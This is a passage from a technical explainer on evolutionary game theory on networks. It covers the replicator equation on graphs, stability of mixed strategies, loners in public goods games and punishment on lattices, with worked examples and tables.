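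q<sub>j|i</sub> = [(k − 2)x<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>]/(k − 1),

where δ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if i and j are the same strategy and 0 otherwise. In other words, a neighbour shares the player's strategy through recent copying with probability 1/(k − 1), and is otherwise like a random draw from the whole population. Take a strategy with a share of 10 percent on a network with four neighbours. A neighbour of someone who uses it also uses it with probability 40 percent, while for a neighbour of anyone else the figure is about 7 percent.

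The pairs now depend only on the shares, so we can substitute them and keep an equation for the shares alone.

### The corrected payoffs

The derivation is shortest for birth-death updating. Shares change only where an i-player and a j-player are neighbours and one replaces the other. Of the i-player's other k − 1 neighbours, on average one is an extra i-player and k − 2 are like random draws. Let a<sub>ij</sub> be the payoff to i against j, and f<sub>i</sub> the average payoff that i would get in a well-mixed population. The two neighbours then earn

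a<sub>ij</sub> + a<sub>ii</sub> + (k − 2)f<sub>i</sub> and a<sub>ji</sub> + a<sub>jj</sub> + (k − 2)f<sub>j</sub>.

Subtract the second from the first and divide by k − 2. The result is f<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>j</sub> + h<sub>ij</sub>, where

h<sub>ij</sub> = (a<sub>ii</sub> + a<sub>ij</sub> − a<sub>ji</sub> − a<sub>jj</sub>)/(k − 2).

Averaging over all possible rivals j gives the replicator equation on graphs,

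dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = x<sub>i</sub>[Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>j</sub>(a<sub>ij</sub> + h<sub>ij</sub>) − f̄],

apart from a constant factor that affects only the speed. Pairwise comparison leads to the same equation.

Under death-birth updating, the rivals are neighbours of a player who has just died, and usually not of each other. Both also played against the dead player, who may have used i, j or something else. Averaging over these possibilities changes the correction to

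h<sub>ij</sub> = [(k + 1)a<sub>ii</sub> + a<sub>ij</sub> − a<sub>ji</sub> − (k + 1)a<sub>jj</sub>]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

The payoffs a strategy gets against its own kind now have k + 1 times the weight of the payoffs it gets against other strategies. This favors cooperators, who do well among themselves. Under birth-death updating, the two kinds of payoff have equal weight, so the help a cooperator gives its direct rival counts fully against the cooperator.

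In the donation game with four neighbours, b = 5 and c = 1, the death-birth correction for a cooperator against a defector is (5 × 4 − 1 − 5 − 0)/(5 × 2) = 1.4. The birth-death correction is (4 − 1 − 5 − 0)/2 = −1. Under each rule, the defector's correction has the same size and the opposite sign.

| Payoff | Well-mixed | Death-birth | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator against cooperator | 4 | 4 | 4 |
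| defector against cooperator | 5 | 3.6 | 6 |
| cooperator against defector | −1 | 0.4 | −2 |
| defector against defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With death-birth updating, cooperating yields a payoff 0.4 higher than defecting against either type, so cooperators take over from any starting share. In general, this advantage is k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)], which is positive exactly when b/c > k, so the equation reproduces the 2006 rule. With birth-death updating, the defectors' advantage grows from 1 to 2.

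### A stability test that the network cannot change

In either formula, the correction is antisymmetric, meaning that exchanging i and j reverses its sign: h<sub>ji</sub> = −h<sub>ij</sub>. Its average over the whole population is zero, so for given shares the average payoff is the same as without a network. The correction also doesn't affect a standard test for stability.

The test concerns a resting point at which all strategies are present. Shift the shares slightly, by amounts z<sub>i</sub> that add up to zero, and compute

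Σ<sub>i,j</sub> z<sub>i</sub>a<sub>ij</sub>z<sub>j</sub>.

If this sum is negative, the strategies that have become more common do worse relative to the others, which pushes the population back. If it is negative for every shift, the mixture is stable, and the population reaches it from any starting point that includes all the strategies. A network replaces a<sub>ij</sub> with a<sub>ij</sub> + h<sub>ij</sub>. For each pair of strategies, this adds z<sub>i</sub>h<sub>ij</sub>z<sub>j</sub> and z<sub>j</sub>h<sub>ji</sub>z<sub>i</sub> to the sum, which cancel, so the sum stays the same for every number of neighbours and every update rule considered here.

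With two strategies, the shares can shift only between those two, so the test reduces to the sign of R − S − T + P. Any mixture is stable if this is negative and unstable if it is positive, in which case the starting shares determine which strategy wins. The network cannot make a stable mixture unstable or an unstable one stable, though it has many other effects.

In the snowdrift game with b = 1.5 and c = 1, a network with four neighbours and death-birth updating raises the stable share of cooperators from 50 to 90 percent, and defectors disappear once b/c exceeds 1.7. The network can also create a mixture where there was none. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's example, a prisoner's dilemma with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, cooperators and defectors settle at equal shares under death-birth updating with three neighbours. When R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, R − S − T + P is positive, and cooperators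 take over only if they start with more than five sevenths of the population.

The donation game, the most studied game in this field, is an unusually simple case. Its value of R − S − T + P is zero, so one type always displaces the other except at the borderline b/c = k.

With three or more strategies, the shares can shift in many directions, and the sum can be negative for some directions and positive for others. When the sum's sign varies in this way, the test is inconclusive and the network can affect stability.

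### Rock, paper, scissors on a network

In many versions of rock-paper-scissors, the network does not affect stability. If the game is zero-sum, the network's correction to the payoffs is proportional to the original payoffs and changes only the speed of the cycle. If ties have a payoff of zero, the population spirals inwards or outwards under the same conditions as in a well-mixed population.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's own example has unequal payoffs for ties:

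| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| strategy 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| strategy 3 | −1 | 6 | 2 |

Strategy 2 beats 1, strategy 3 beats 2, and strategy 1 beats 3. In a well-mixed population, the swings in their frequencies grow until two of the three strategies die out. On a network where each player has three neighbours, the population spirals in to a steady mixture of all three under death-birth updating. The mixture is also stable under imitation, where players may keep their own strategy, but not under birth-death updating.

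The margins near the corners of the triangle, where nearly everyone plays one strategy, explain the change in stability. Near each corner, the strategy that beats the common one grows and the strategy that loses to it shrinks. In a replicator equation, all three strategies persist if the product of the three winning margins exceeds the product of the three losing margins (Durrett, 2014, *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*).

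| Nearly everyone plays | Winning margin, well-mixed | Losing margin, well-mixed | Winning margin, network | Losing margin, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| strategy 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 7 |
| strategy 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| product | 4 | 6 | 9.4 | 2.6 |

Each pairwise contest has the same winner with and without the network. Testing the strategies two at a time would therefore show no qualitative difference between a population that keeps all three and one that loses two of them. More generally, when cooperators are part of a cycle, we cannot infer from pairwise results whether the network will stabilize it.

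The network in this example also changes the shares of strategies 1, 2 and 3 from 50, 21 and 29 percent to 22, 11 and 67 percent. It stabilizes the mixture only if it is sparse. Under death-birth updating, the mixture is stable with up to eight neighbours but becomes unstable again with ten or more.

### Resisting a rare invader

A population in which everyone plays the same strategy is easier to analyse. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008), in *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, used the corrected payoffs to find when such a population resists a small number of invaders. Suppose the residents play A and the invaders play B, with R, S, T and P as before. In a well-mixed population A is stable if R > T. On a network with death-birth updating, the condition is

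(k² − 1)R + S > (k² − k − 1)T + (k + 1)P,

and with birth-death updating it is

(k − 1)R + S > (k − 1)T + P.

With four neighbours, the death-birth condition is 15R + S > 11T + 5P. The payoffs S and P matter because invaders who are rare in the population still have other invaders as neighbours. Even if the first invaders appear at scattered sites, copying soon gathers their descendants into clusters. An invader with one known neighbour has, on average, one fellow invader among the other k − 1. Ohtsuki and Nowak therefore picture the invaders as a line that starts somewhere in the population of residents and extends indefinitely. The residents are stable if the tip of this line is more likely to shrink than to grow. Calculating the payoffs of the players around the tip gives exactly the conditions above.

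A strategy can resist invasion in a well-mixed population but not on a network, or the reverse. When R = 1, S = 3, T = 2 and P = 0, invaders do better than residents in a well-mixed population. They fail on a network where each individual has three neighbours, because the residents next to them earn 3 from each encounter with an invader. When R = 2, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 3, residents resist invasion in a well-mixed population but not on the network. There, an invader earns only 1 from an encounter with a resident, but the resident earns 0, and invaders earn 3 from each other.

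If "the result survives" means that a strategy still resists rare invaders, extra strategies cause less trouble than they do for mixtures. Rare invaders hardly affect each other, so a strategy is stable if it resists each rival separately, and each new strategy adds one more rival to check. For example, cooperators on a network with death-birth updating resist defectors when b/c > k, however many other strategies exist.

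The network does not prevent drift between strategies that always earn the same payoff, such as unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat in a population without defectors. All four payoffs between two such strategies are equal, so the correction is zero and the two sides of the condition are equal.

Ohtsuki and Nowak checked the conditions with simulations of 10,000 players. They changed 100 random residents into invaders, let each player update five times on average, and then counted the invaders, repeating this 10,000 times for each setting. On random networks of equal degree, the conditions predicted the results well. On lattices, the fit was very good with three neighbours, fairly good with four and poor with six. Pair approximation assumes a network without loops, but the shortest loops in these lattices have six, four and three steps respectively.

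### Games in groups

In a group game on a network, each player organises a group with its k neighbours and also joins the groups they organise. It therefore plays in k + 1 groups, and its payoff depends on players two steps away. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* extends the replicator equation to these games for any number of strategies.

The first step is to count the possible groups of co-players. If only the number of co-players using each strategy matters, k co-players with n available strategies can form (k + n − 1)!/[k!(n − 1)!] different groups, which is the number of ways to put k identical balls into n boxes. With four neighbours and three strategies, there are 15 groups for each strategy a player might use, so the payoff table has 45 entries, compared with nine in a game between pairs.

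The settled values of q<sub>j|i</sub>, which are the same as before, give the probability of each group and therefore the expected payoffs. Under pairwise comparison the shares follow

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = (w/2)x<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub><sup>(0)</sup> − π<sub>i</sub><sup>(1)</sup>),

where π<sub>i</sub><sup>(0)</sup> is the expected total payoff of an i-player and π<sub>i</sub><sup>(1)</sup> is that of its neighbours. Under death-birth updating, the comparison is with players two steps away.

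Setting up the equation takes little computation. With n strategies, pairwise comparison requires at most n(2n − 1) different average payoffs, or 15 for three strategies and 45 for five. The number grows with the square of n, or with its cube under death-birth updating. These figures somewhat understate the work, because each average is a sum over possible groups. Still, a researcher can now scan a range of payoffs without simulating each case, for example to find how severe punishment must be to eliminate defectors.

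Such equations can behave in far more complicated ways than those for pairwise games. A replicator equation for a pairwise game has at most one isolated resting point at which all strategies are present. The same limit applies on a network, because correcting the payoffs still leaves a replicator equation of this kind. With four or more strategies, the population may still cycle or fluctuate chaotically.

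Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) proved in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* that a game with n strategies, played in groups of d players in a well-mixed population, has at most (d − 1)<sup>n−1</sup> resting points with all strategies present. A game with four players and three strategies can have nine such points, though not all of them can be stable. Few games reach the maximum. When Gokhale and Traulsen drew the payoffs at random, about 24 percent of games of this size had two or more such points. Real games are hardly random draws, so this percentage is a poor guide to how often they have several mixtures, but such games are clearly not exceptional. In a game with several mixtures, the starting shares may decide which strategies survive, and a simulation from a single starting point can miss the other outcomes.

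### Loops, hubs and finite populations

"Weak selection" has a narrower meaning for the replicator equation on graphs than for the theorem with two structure coefficients. In the theorem, the selection strength w goes to zero while the population size N stays fixed, so chance dominates and the population wanders between strategies. The replicator equation also requires a small w, but Nw must be large so that selection outweighs chance. In a population of 10,000, w must therefore be well above 0.0001 and well below 1. As a result, a finding that a strategy is favoured and a finding that a mixture is stable may apply to the same game at different selection strengths.

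Loops in the network are a more serious difficulty. Durrett replaced pair approximation with a rigorous proof for any number of strategies on infinite lattices of three or more dimensions. At small selection strengths, the local shares follow a replicator equation with an added term for their spread through space. The corrected payoffs have the form

h<sub>ij</sub> = α(a<sub>ii</sub> − a<sub>jj</sub>) + β(a<sub>ij</sub> − a<sub>ji</sub>),

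where α and β depend on the chances that random walks from nearby sites never meet. This correction is antisymmetric too, so the lattice cannot change the result of the stability test.

On a cubic lattice, where every player has k = 6 neighbours, Durrett's figures for death-birth updating give α ≈ 0.58 and β ≈ 0.27, while pair approximation gives 0.25 and 0.04. With either pair of values, cooperators beat defectors in the donation game when b/c > 6, because the approximation's errors in α and β cancel for these payoffs. The success of the b/c > k rule is therefore poor evidence that pair approximation gives the right correction for other games and strategies.

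Durrett also proved that three strategies coexist on the lattice in many games where the corrected replicator equation predicts coexistence. He left open a general condition for coexistence in rock-paper-scissors and the outcome of games with two stable states, where the winner probably depends on which state advances at the border between them.

Irregular networks are even harder to analyse. Ohtsuki and Nowak conjectured in 2006 that their equation also holds on many of them, with the average number of neighbours in place of k. Chen (2020), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, proved part of this for death-birth updating. On many large irregular networks, the shares of any number of strategies follow a replicator equation with a correction of Durrett's form. The proof allows loops but requires selection strength to lie in the range described above. The constants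 again come from random walks on the particular network, and nobody has shown whether or how the average number of neighbours determines them.

The proof also does not cover two popular kinds of network. It assumes that no player has vastly more links than the average, which excludes stars and scale-free networks with very large hubs. It also assumes selection so weak that it has no effect on the square lattice in the limit. Durrett's theorem does not apply in two dimensions either, so neither result covers the lattice where Nowak and May first saw clusters of cooperators.

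Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, gives an approximation for networks made of large communities with few links between them. Everyone within a community has the same number of neighbours, but that number can differ between communities. Cassese averages the corrections over the communities, weighted by size. If half the players have three neighbours and half have five, cooperators beat defectors under death-birth updating once b/c exceeds about 3.5, which is below the average of four neighbours. This result deserves some caution because the formula uses the same strategy shares for every community, while at b/c = 4 we would expect cooperators to gain ground in the sparser community and lose it in the denser one.

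For finite irregular networks, exact results with several strategies describe long-run shares rather than stability. For example, *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) studies players who interact on two networks at once. A strategy is a pair of probabilities, one for cooperating on each network, and the method gives the long-run share of any such pair under weak selection. According to Wang and colleagues, such calculations exceed a laptop's memory at about 1,000 players, and the largest network in the literature has about 5,000, whereas the same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000.

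## What happens when players may abstain?

In most two-strategy models, every player must take part in the game. When players may abstain, defectors can run short of people to exploit, and cooperators can survive even when cooperation brings much smaller benefits. They survive as part of a cycle in which the most common strategy keeps changing, so cooperation persists even though no cooperative state is stable.

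### Why cooperators come back

In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) added loners to the public goods game in a well-mixed population. From time to time, N random players are invited to form a group. Loners decline and collect a fixed income, ℓ. Those who accept play the usual game, in which each cooperator contributes 1 and contributions are multiplied by r. A player who is the only participant also gets ℓ. This income lies between 0 and r − 1, so abstaining is better than joining a group of defectors but worse than joining a group of cooperators. Players commit to a strategy before they know who else will take part, they cannot recognise defectors, and loners are not fined for abstaining.

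In the cycle described earlier, defectors displace cooperators, loners displace defectors and cooperators displace loners. The last step is the least obvious, because a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same group. Cooperators can still earn more on average if they tend to be in groups with more cooperators, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Hauert and colleagues illustrate it with two groups of ten players and r = 5. The first group has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The second has two cooperators, who earn nothing, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Defectors do better in both groups, yet cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6.

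When loners are common, groups are small, and each player's own choice largely determines how good its group is. In a group of S players, a contribution of 1 returns r/S to the contributor, so it pays for itself if S is smaller than r. Averaged over all possible groups, the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's payoff depends only on the loners' share of the population, z:

P<sub>C</sub> − P<sub>D</sub> = (r/N)(1 + z + z² + … + z<sup>N−1</sup>) − 1 − (r − 1)z<sup>N−1</sup>.

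With groups of up to five and r = 3, this difference is positive once loners make up more than about 46 percent of the population. If nearly everyone is a loner, almost every group that forms is a pair, and a contributor gets back r/2 times what they put in. Cooperators therefore recover fully only if r exceeds 2, in which case the population follows the closed loops described earlier. At lower values of r, the population keeps returning to a state with only loners, with brief bursts of cooperation in between.

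Over a full loop, the average shares of cooperators, defectors and loners equal their shares at the resting point inside the loop. At that point, participants must earn as much as loners, who earn ℓ. Participants who find a group earn, on average, r − 1 times the fraction of participants who cooperate, so this fraction must be ℓ/(r − 1). With ℓ = 1 and r = 3, half of the participants cooperate. If groups have up to five members, the population averages 27 percent cooperators, 27 percent defectors and 46 percent loners.

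The average payoff over a loop is also ℓ, the same as if there were no public good. The option to abstain thus sustains cooperation in a well-mixed population without raising anyone's average payoff.

The population keeps oscillating between strategies if players copy any randomly chosen player who is doing better than they are. If they instead switch to whatever strategy is currently best, the oscillations shrink and the population settles into a mixture. According to EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, Semmann and colleagues confirmed the oscillations in an experiment in 2003.

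Closed loops are fragile in a finite population because nothing returns the population to a loop it has left. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) reviews calculations showing that, in simple rock-paper-scissors models, chance moves the population between loops until two of the three strategies die out. The time this takes grows in proportion to the population size. Mutation can prevent these extinctions. In a variant with empty sites, frequent mutation produces a steady mixture, and rarer mutation produces a regular cycle.

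### Lower thresholds on lattices

Clusters give cooperators some protection on a lattice, and loners add to it. In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, Szabó and Hauert simulated groups of a player and its four neighbours on a square lattice, with a loner's payoff of ℓ = 1 and a pairwise comparison rule with little noise. Without loners, cooperators died out when r was below 4.526, which is close to the value of 5 at which a player in a full group gets back all of its own contribution. With loners, all three strategies persisted from r = 2 to r = 4.6. Below 2, loners took over, because even players in a group of cooperators earn less than ℓ. Above 4.6, loners died out, and cooperators and defectors coexisted as they do in the compulsory game.

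In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, Hauert and Szabó (2003) repeated the comparison for several group sizes, with ℓ = 0.8 and different scoring and copying rules. The table gives the value of r above which cooperators persist.

| Study | Group size | Loner's income | Without loners | With loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Hauert | 5 | 1 | 4.53 | 2 |
| Hauert and colleagues | 9 | 1 | 3.90 | 2 |
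| Hauert and Szabó | 9 | 0.8 | 3.27 | 2.03 |
| Hauert and Szabó | 7 | 0.8 | 2.75 | 1.8 |
| Hauert and Szabó | 5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Hauert and Szabó | 2 | 0.8 | 1.74 | 1.8 |

Without loners, the threshold for groups of five ranges from 2.4 to 4.53, depending on how players are scored and how they copy each other, but with loners it is always at or near 1 + ℓ, the value above which mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than abstaining. The three-strategy result is therefore less sensitive to the details of the model than the two-strategy result.

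The last row, for pairs of players on a square lattice, is an exception because loners slightly narrow the range of r in which cooperators survive. Loners take over whenever r is below 1.8, even between 1.74 and 1.8, where cooperators would survive a compulsory game. Abstaining extends the range of cooperation only if the loner's income is below r<sub>c</sub> − 1, where r<sub>c</sub> is the threshold without loners.

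Cooperators can survive without making the population better off. In the simulations with groups of nine and ℓ = 1, the average payoff at low r fell below the loner's income, even though cooperators earned considerably more than defectors. The players would have earned more on average if everyone had abstained.

### Moving fronts and long-range links

Just above r = 2, the lattice consists mostly of large areas of cooperators and loners. Small islands of defectors spread into the areas of cooperators, loners then replace the defectors, and cooperators replace the loners. The fronts between these areas travel across the lattice indefinitely. Every site keeps changing strategy, but different regions are at different stages of the cycle, so on a large lattice the overall shares barely change. In the simplest spatial version of rock-paper-scissors, which Szabó and Fáth review, fronts advance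 by about one site in the time it takes each player to update once. Where areas of all three strategies meet at a point, the fronts rotate around it and can form spirals.

A steady share of cooperators on a lattice is therefore poor evidence that cooperation is stable in any one place. Defectors can invade any cluster of cooperators, and the overall share stays steady only because other clusters are growing.

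This cancelling out happens only when links are local. Szabó and Hauert, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, compared a square lattice with a random network on which every player also has four neighbours. In each pairwise game, two cooperators received 1 each and two defectors received nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector received T, a value between 1 and 2, and the cooperator received nothing. If either player abstained, both received 0.3.

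In a well-mixed population, this game always ends with only loners, because a single cooperator has no partner and two cooperators rarely meet. On the lattice, cooperators survive at every T, whereas without loners they die out above about T = 1.1 even at the most favourable level of noise. Loners disappear from the lattice only when T is below 1.026, where defectors are too rare to sustain them.

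The random network gives the same kind of steady mixture up to T = 1.485. Above that, the whole population swings between the three strategies, and the swings widen as T rises. Above about 1.82, the swings grow until one strategy dies out. Cooperators usually die out first, and loners then displace the defectors. In a population of a million with T = 1.8, about 87 percent of runs ended with only loners and 13 percent with only defectors.

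A small share of random links synchronises regions that would otherwise be out of step. Szabó and Fáth report that redirecting about a tenth of the lattice's links to random players is enough to make this game behave as it does on a random network. In plain rock-paper-scissors on a lattice, population-wide swings begin when players meet a random player instead of a neighbour in 2 percent of encounters. At 17 percent, two of the three strategies die out.

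These results also show that the number of neighbours alone does not determine the outcome. The rule b/c > k takes only the degree k from the network, yet here one network stays steady while another with the same k ends in extinction. Pair approximation, which does not distinguish between the two, predicts that swings begin at T = 1.467 and lead to extinction above about 1.85. This is roughly right for the random network but wrong for the lattice. Coexistence may be easier on networks with unequal numbers of neighbours. Szolnoki and colleagues cite work by Masuda and Konno in which such differences helped three cyclically competing species to coexist.

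Small populations can also break the cycle, sometimes in the cooperators' favour. In the public goods game just above r = 2, defectors are so rare that they can die out by chance unless the lattice is very large. Cooperators then displace the loners, and everyone cooperates. This lasts only until a new defector appears, so a small simulation that ends this way might make cooperation look more successful than it is.

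### The paradox of the strengthened competitor

In a cycle, making a strategy stronger tends to benefit the strategy that displaces it. Suppose that 1 displaces 2 at rate v<sub>12</sub>, 2 displaces 3 at rate v<sub>23</sub>, and 3 displaces 1 at rate v<sub>31</sub>. In a well-mixed population, the shares at the resting point are

x<sub>1</sub> = v<sub>23</sub>/V, x<sub>2</sub> = v<sub>31</sub>/V and x<sub>3</sub> = v<sub>12</sub>/V,

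where V is the sum of the three rates. With equal rates, each strategy has a third of the population. If v<sub>12</sub> doubles, strategy 1 displaces its victims twice as fast, yet its share falls to a quarter, while the share of strategy 3 rises to a half. Strategy 1 reduces strategy 2, which was holding strategy 3 in check, and strategy 3 then grows at the expense of strategy 1.

In the pairwise game on the lattice, raising T increases only the payoff of defectors, yet defectors become rarer and loners more common.

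Making cooperation more productive by raising r may not increase the share of cooperators when players can abstain. A higher r helps cooperators displace loners, which in turn helps defectors. In the well-mixed game with groups of up to five and ℓ = 1, raising r from 3 to 4 leaves the average share of cooperators at about 27 percent, while the share of defectors rises from 27 to 53 percent and that of loners falls from 46 to 20 percent. Szabó and Hauert saw a similar pattern on the lattice, where the cooperators' share varied little over the whole range in which the three strategies coexist.

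Being weak can also help a strategy survive when chance ends the cycle. In well-mixed rock-paper-scissors models where strategies replace each other at unequal rates, the strategy that is slowest to replace the one it beats is the most likely to be the last one left. Szolnoki and colleagues call this the "law of the weakest".

### Loners under weak selection

These simulations measure the level of cooperation under fairly strong selection. The theorem of Tarnita, Wage and Nowak can show whether weak selection also favours cooperators. It can be applied, for example, to the donation game with c = 1 on a large network where everyone has four neighbours, with death-birth updating and rare mutation. If either player abstains, both receive 0.2.

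| Payoff to | against a cooperator | against a defector | against a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cooperator | b − 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| a defector | b | 0 | 0.2 |
| a loner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With four neighbours, σ is 5/3, and the margins σa<sub>ii</sub> + a<sub>ij</sub> − a<sub>ji</sub> − σa<sub>jj</sub> come out as follows:

- cooperators beat defectors by (5/3)(b − 1) − 1 − b = (2/3)(b − 4)
- cooperators beat loners by (5/3)(b − 1 − 0.2) = (5/3)(b − 1.2)
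- loners beat defectors by (5/3)(0.2) = 1/3

When b is between 1.2 and 4, the first margin is negative and the other two are positive, so the strategies form a cycle. Adding up each strategy's margins gives its total:

- cooperators: (2/3)(b − 4) + (5/3)(b − 1.2) = (7/3)(b − 2)
- defectors: −(2/3)(b − 4) − 1/3 = (2/3)(3.5 − b)
- loners: −(5/3)(b − 1.2) + 1/3 = (5/3)(1.4 − b)

Selection favours a strategy when its total is positive, so it favours cooperators when b > 2 and defectors when b < 3.5. Cooperators outnumber defectors when (7/3)(b − 2) exceeds (2/3)(3.5 − b), which simplifies to b > 7/3. Without loners, b must exceed 4. The same calculation with σ = 1 gives the values for a large well-mixed population.

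| What happens above the threshold value of b | Well-mixed population | Network with four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Selection opposes loners | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Selection favours cooperators | 3.2 | 2 |
| Cooperators outnumber defectors | 5 | 2.33 |
| Selection opposes defectors | never | 3.5 |
| Cooperators outnumber defectors if there are no loners | never | 4 |

The loner's payoff doesn't affect whether cooperators outnumber defectors, because it lowers both groups' totals equally. For any number of neighbours k, cooperators outnumber defectors when b/c > (5k + 1)/(k + 5). This threshold approaches 5 as k grows, so adding loners lets cooperators outnumber defectors even in a well-mixed population if b is more than five times c.

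In this example, selection favours cooperators between b = 2 and b = 7/3 even though defectors are more common. As in the earlier example with loners, a weak third strategy raises the frequencies of both others above one third. Selection still favours defectors as well up to b = 3.5, and until b reaches 4, a population of cooperators is more likely to turn into one of defectors than the reverse. Cooperators lead at b = 3 only because they replace loners so often. Their margin of 3 over loners outweighs the 2/3 by which they lose to defectors.

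With mutation this rare, the whole population nearly always plays a single strategy. Weak selection keeps each strategy's share of the time close to a third, so there is no cooperation about two thirds of the time.

Frequent mutation removes the cooperators' lead in a well-mixed population. All three strategies are then about equally common. A defector earns 1 more than a cooperator against either a cooperator or a defector, and the same against a loner, so defectors outnumber cooperators at every b.

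### Players with more than one option

A loner in these models abstains from every game. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics*, instead gave each player a set of strategies to choose from, such as "cooperate or abstain" or "defect or abstain". Three of the seven possible sets contain only one strategy. During an encounter, players reconsider their strategies in random order. A player picks another strategy from its set, works out what that strategy would earn against the partner's current one, and is more likely to switch if the gain is larger. The introspection strength measures how closely switching follows payoffs. Higher-earning sets also spread through the population, but more slowly than players switch strategies.

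With c = 1 and an abstainer's payoff of 0.25, two players who can cooperate or abstain spend a fraction

e<sup>x</sup>/(e<sup>x</sup> + 3)

of their time in mutual cooperation, where x is the introspection strength times (b − 1.25). At b = 3, this fraction is 28 percent for an introspection strength of 0.1, 66 percent for a strength of 1, and practically 100 percent for a strength of 10. Against an unconditional defector, the same player cooperates 47 percent of the time at a strength of 0.1, 22 percent at 1, and almost never at 10. Once the strength exceeds about 0.6, a population of such players earns more from each other than a rare defector earns from them, so pure defectors cannot invade.

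This is a stronger result than ordinary loners achieve, and abstention alone does not explain it. The players leave when their partner defects, which is a form of reciprocity. By contrast, Hauert's loners decide in advance and protect cooperators only by changing the make-up of the population.

Weak introspection has the opposite effect. When all seven sets compete in a well-mixed population at b = 3 and an introspection strength of 0.1, players who can only abstain take over. They do so even though they score just 1.75 points in a round-robin tournament among the seven sets, which unconditional defectors win with 7.35. In the paper's text, abstainers are the winners of this tournament, but in its table of scores they are not. Defectors get their points from sets that include cooperation. As those sets disappear, defectors are left playing each other and earn nothing, while abstainers still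 get 0.25.

On a square lattice with four neighbours, b = 3 and all seven sets, the outcome changes several times as introspection grows stronger:

| Introspection strength | Outcome on the lattice |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | pure abstainers take over |
| 0.5 to 2 | several sets coexist |
| 2 to 5 | unconditional cooperators increasingly prevail |
| above 5 | players who can cooperate or abstain take over |

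In the third row, at a strength of 3, the simulations ended with only unconditional cooperators, which looks like the best outcome for cooperation. These cooperators had survived inside clusters of players who could cooperate or abstain and who kept defectors away. Once the defectors were gone, the unconditional cooperators earned slightly more than the others because they never abstained by mistake, and they replaced them. The resulting population cannot abstain if defectors return.

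## Does punishment protect cooperation once every kind of punisher is allowed?

Loners protect cooperators only indirectly, by making groups smaller. Punishers act directly: they contribute like other cooperators, then give up some of their own payoff to fine defectors. In a well-mixed population this usually fails, because cooperators who leave the punishing to others get higher payoffs. A network can solve that problem if fines are high enough. But most models that reach this conclusion allow only cooperators to punish and only defectors to be punished. If players may also punish cooperators, high fines on a network no longer guarantee that defectors disappear.

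### Why a high fine is not enough

In a public goods game with groups of five, r = 3 and c = 1, a contribution of 1 returns 0.6 to the contributor, so contributing lowers their payoff by 0.4 per game. A peer punisher contributes and also pays α = 0.7 for each defector in its group, and each of those defectors pays a fine β.

If nearly everyone punishes, a defector saves 0.4 per game by not contributing but loses 4β in fines, so defecting is unprofitable once β exceeds 0.1. If nearly everyone defects, a lone punisher loses 0.4 by contributing and 4 × 0.7 by punishing, a total of 3.2 per game. The typical defector never meets a punisher and so loses nothing, however large the fine. Defection is therefore always stable in a well-mixed population, and the starting shares of punishers and defectors determine which wins.

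Mild cooperators, the second-order free-riders, further weaken the punishers' position. They accumulate by chance when there are no defectors, and they earn 0.7 more than punishers for every defector in the group. Punishers therefore lose ground to them just when defectors have to be stopped. In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) point out that mild cooperators crowd out the punishers they need to survive, after which defectors spread.

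According to *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, earlier models solved both free-rider problems together only where another mechanism already favoured cooperation, such as reputation, selection between groups, voluntary participation or a network.

### How a lattice separates punishers from free-riders

In *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) simulated four strategies on a square lattice: mild cooperators, defectors, punishers, and defectors who punish other defectors. Every player belonged to five groups and copied neighbours by pairwise comparison. The four strategies started in equal shares, placed at random.

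In one run, r was 4.4 and the fine was no higher than the cost of imposing it. After ten rounds of updating, defectors were in the majority. After 100 rounds, the surviving cooperators had formed clusters, and mild cooperators were the most common type. By round 500, mild cooperators and punishers occupied separate areas with defectors between them. By round 2,000, the mild cooperators had disappeared and punishers were a large majority, with a few defectors remaining among them.

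Punishers and mild cooperators separate by chance. They earn the same inside a cluster without defectors, so random copying soon leaves each small cluster with only one of the two types. After that, they rarely compete directly. Each type faces defectors at its own borders, and punishers do better there because their fines lower the defectors' payoffs. On the lattice, defectors therefore eliminate the mild cooperators, who are the second-order free-riders, while punishers take territory from the defectors.

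What survives in the end depends mainly on r and the fine:

| r | Low fine | Intermediate fine | High fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | defectors | – | punishers |
| 3.5 | defectors | defectors and punishers | punishers |
| 4.4 | defectors and mild cooperators | defectors and punishers | punishers |

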